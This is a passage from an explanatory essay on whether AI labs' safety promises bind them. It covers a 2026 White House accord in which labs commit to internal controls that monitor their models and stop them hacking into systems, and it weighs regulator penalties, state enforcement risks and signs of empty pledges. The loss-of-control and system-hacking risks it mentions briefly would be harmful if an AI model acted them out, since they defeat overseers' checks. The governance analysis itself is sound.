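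Amodei thinks careful labs can also start a "race to the top", because good practices attract staff and other companies then copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. The overall effect is bad if even the best practices aren't good enough. Visible good conduct can help a lab recruit, but that benefit is unlikely to outweigh a prize that the lab expects to win only once.

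### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company commits itself to:

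- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They promised to act whether or not a law requires it. This makes the accord stronger than a conditional promise in one respect, because no lab can use a rival's conduct as an excuse.

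The accord is weak in most other respects. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can legally enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the labs have no common auditor or testing method, so one lab's auditor might spend a year inside the company while another's reads a summary. The four commitments also set no limit on speed and don't mention sharing profits.

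METR's presence inside Anthropic is the clearest public example of the outside evaluation the labs promised. But it is weak evidence that the accord works, because Anthropic announced its plan for evaluators more than two weeks before signing.

### Whether the state should enforce the agreement

A government can reduce what a lab gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, releasing early brings 1/3 more than testing, whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty for releasing early is more than 1/3, testing becomes the lab's best choice either way. A regulator that catches half of all breaches would have to set the penalty above 2/3.

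Suppose an early release is worth $5 billion to a lab. If the lab has an even chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation is far too small. A power to stop the release would work better than a fine, especially against a lab that expects to win everything.

Enforcement also protects the labs that want to keep their word, because they no longer have to trust the others. Amodei has called for such a regulator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models, much as aviation authorities ground unsafe aircraft.

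There are serious risks in giving a government this power:

- **The government may want to race too.** At the signing of the accord, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that believes this is one of the players in Tan's model and may not want to slow its own labs.
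- **It may misuse the power.** An agency that can block any model could threaten a lab whose chatbot criticises the president.
- **The labs may write the rules.** They could use them to price out newcomers.
- **The rules may be out of date.** Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a walking tree that takes a whole day to say hello.
- **They stop at the border.** A US agency can't inspect a lab in Hangzhou, and Chinese officials have no reason to take an American lab's word for what it is doing.

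Voluntary promises are unreliable, but the agency could misuse its powers, which is a strong reason to limit them. A narrow law could require labs to admit evaluators, report serious incidents and wait for a safety decision before training or releasing the most dangerous systems. A levy on all labs could pay the evaluators, and a court could quickly review any decision to block a model. The agency would have to publish its reasons so that people could tell a safety decision from a political one.

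Enforcing the public's share of the profits is less urgent than enforcing the labs' safety promises, because a tax office can collect late payments with interest, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. Lawmakers with limited time should start with the safety promises.

### Signs of a promise that binds nobody

A useful exercise is to describe an event that would clearly break the promise. If nobody can, the lab hasn't promised much. These details usually explain why:

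- **The lab judges its own condition.** It will stop for a "value-aligned" rival, or when the risk becomes "unacceptable", and nobody else may decide that this has happened.
- **Everyone is waiting for someone else.** Five labs that each promise to pause once the other four have paused can all keep their word without ever pausing.
- **The condition rewards being behind.** If only a lab with a clear lead has to hold back, none of them does in a close race.
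- **The lab can rewrite the promise overnight.** A year's notice, or the consent of an outside body, would give other people time to respond.
- **Inspectors need permission to publish.** The lab then controls whether its rivals and the public learn about a breach.
- **Only public releases count.** The lab can go on training the same system and using it internally.
- **A breach costs nothing.** There is no deposit, fine or regulator, and the lab expects people to have forgotten by the next release.
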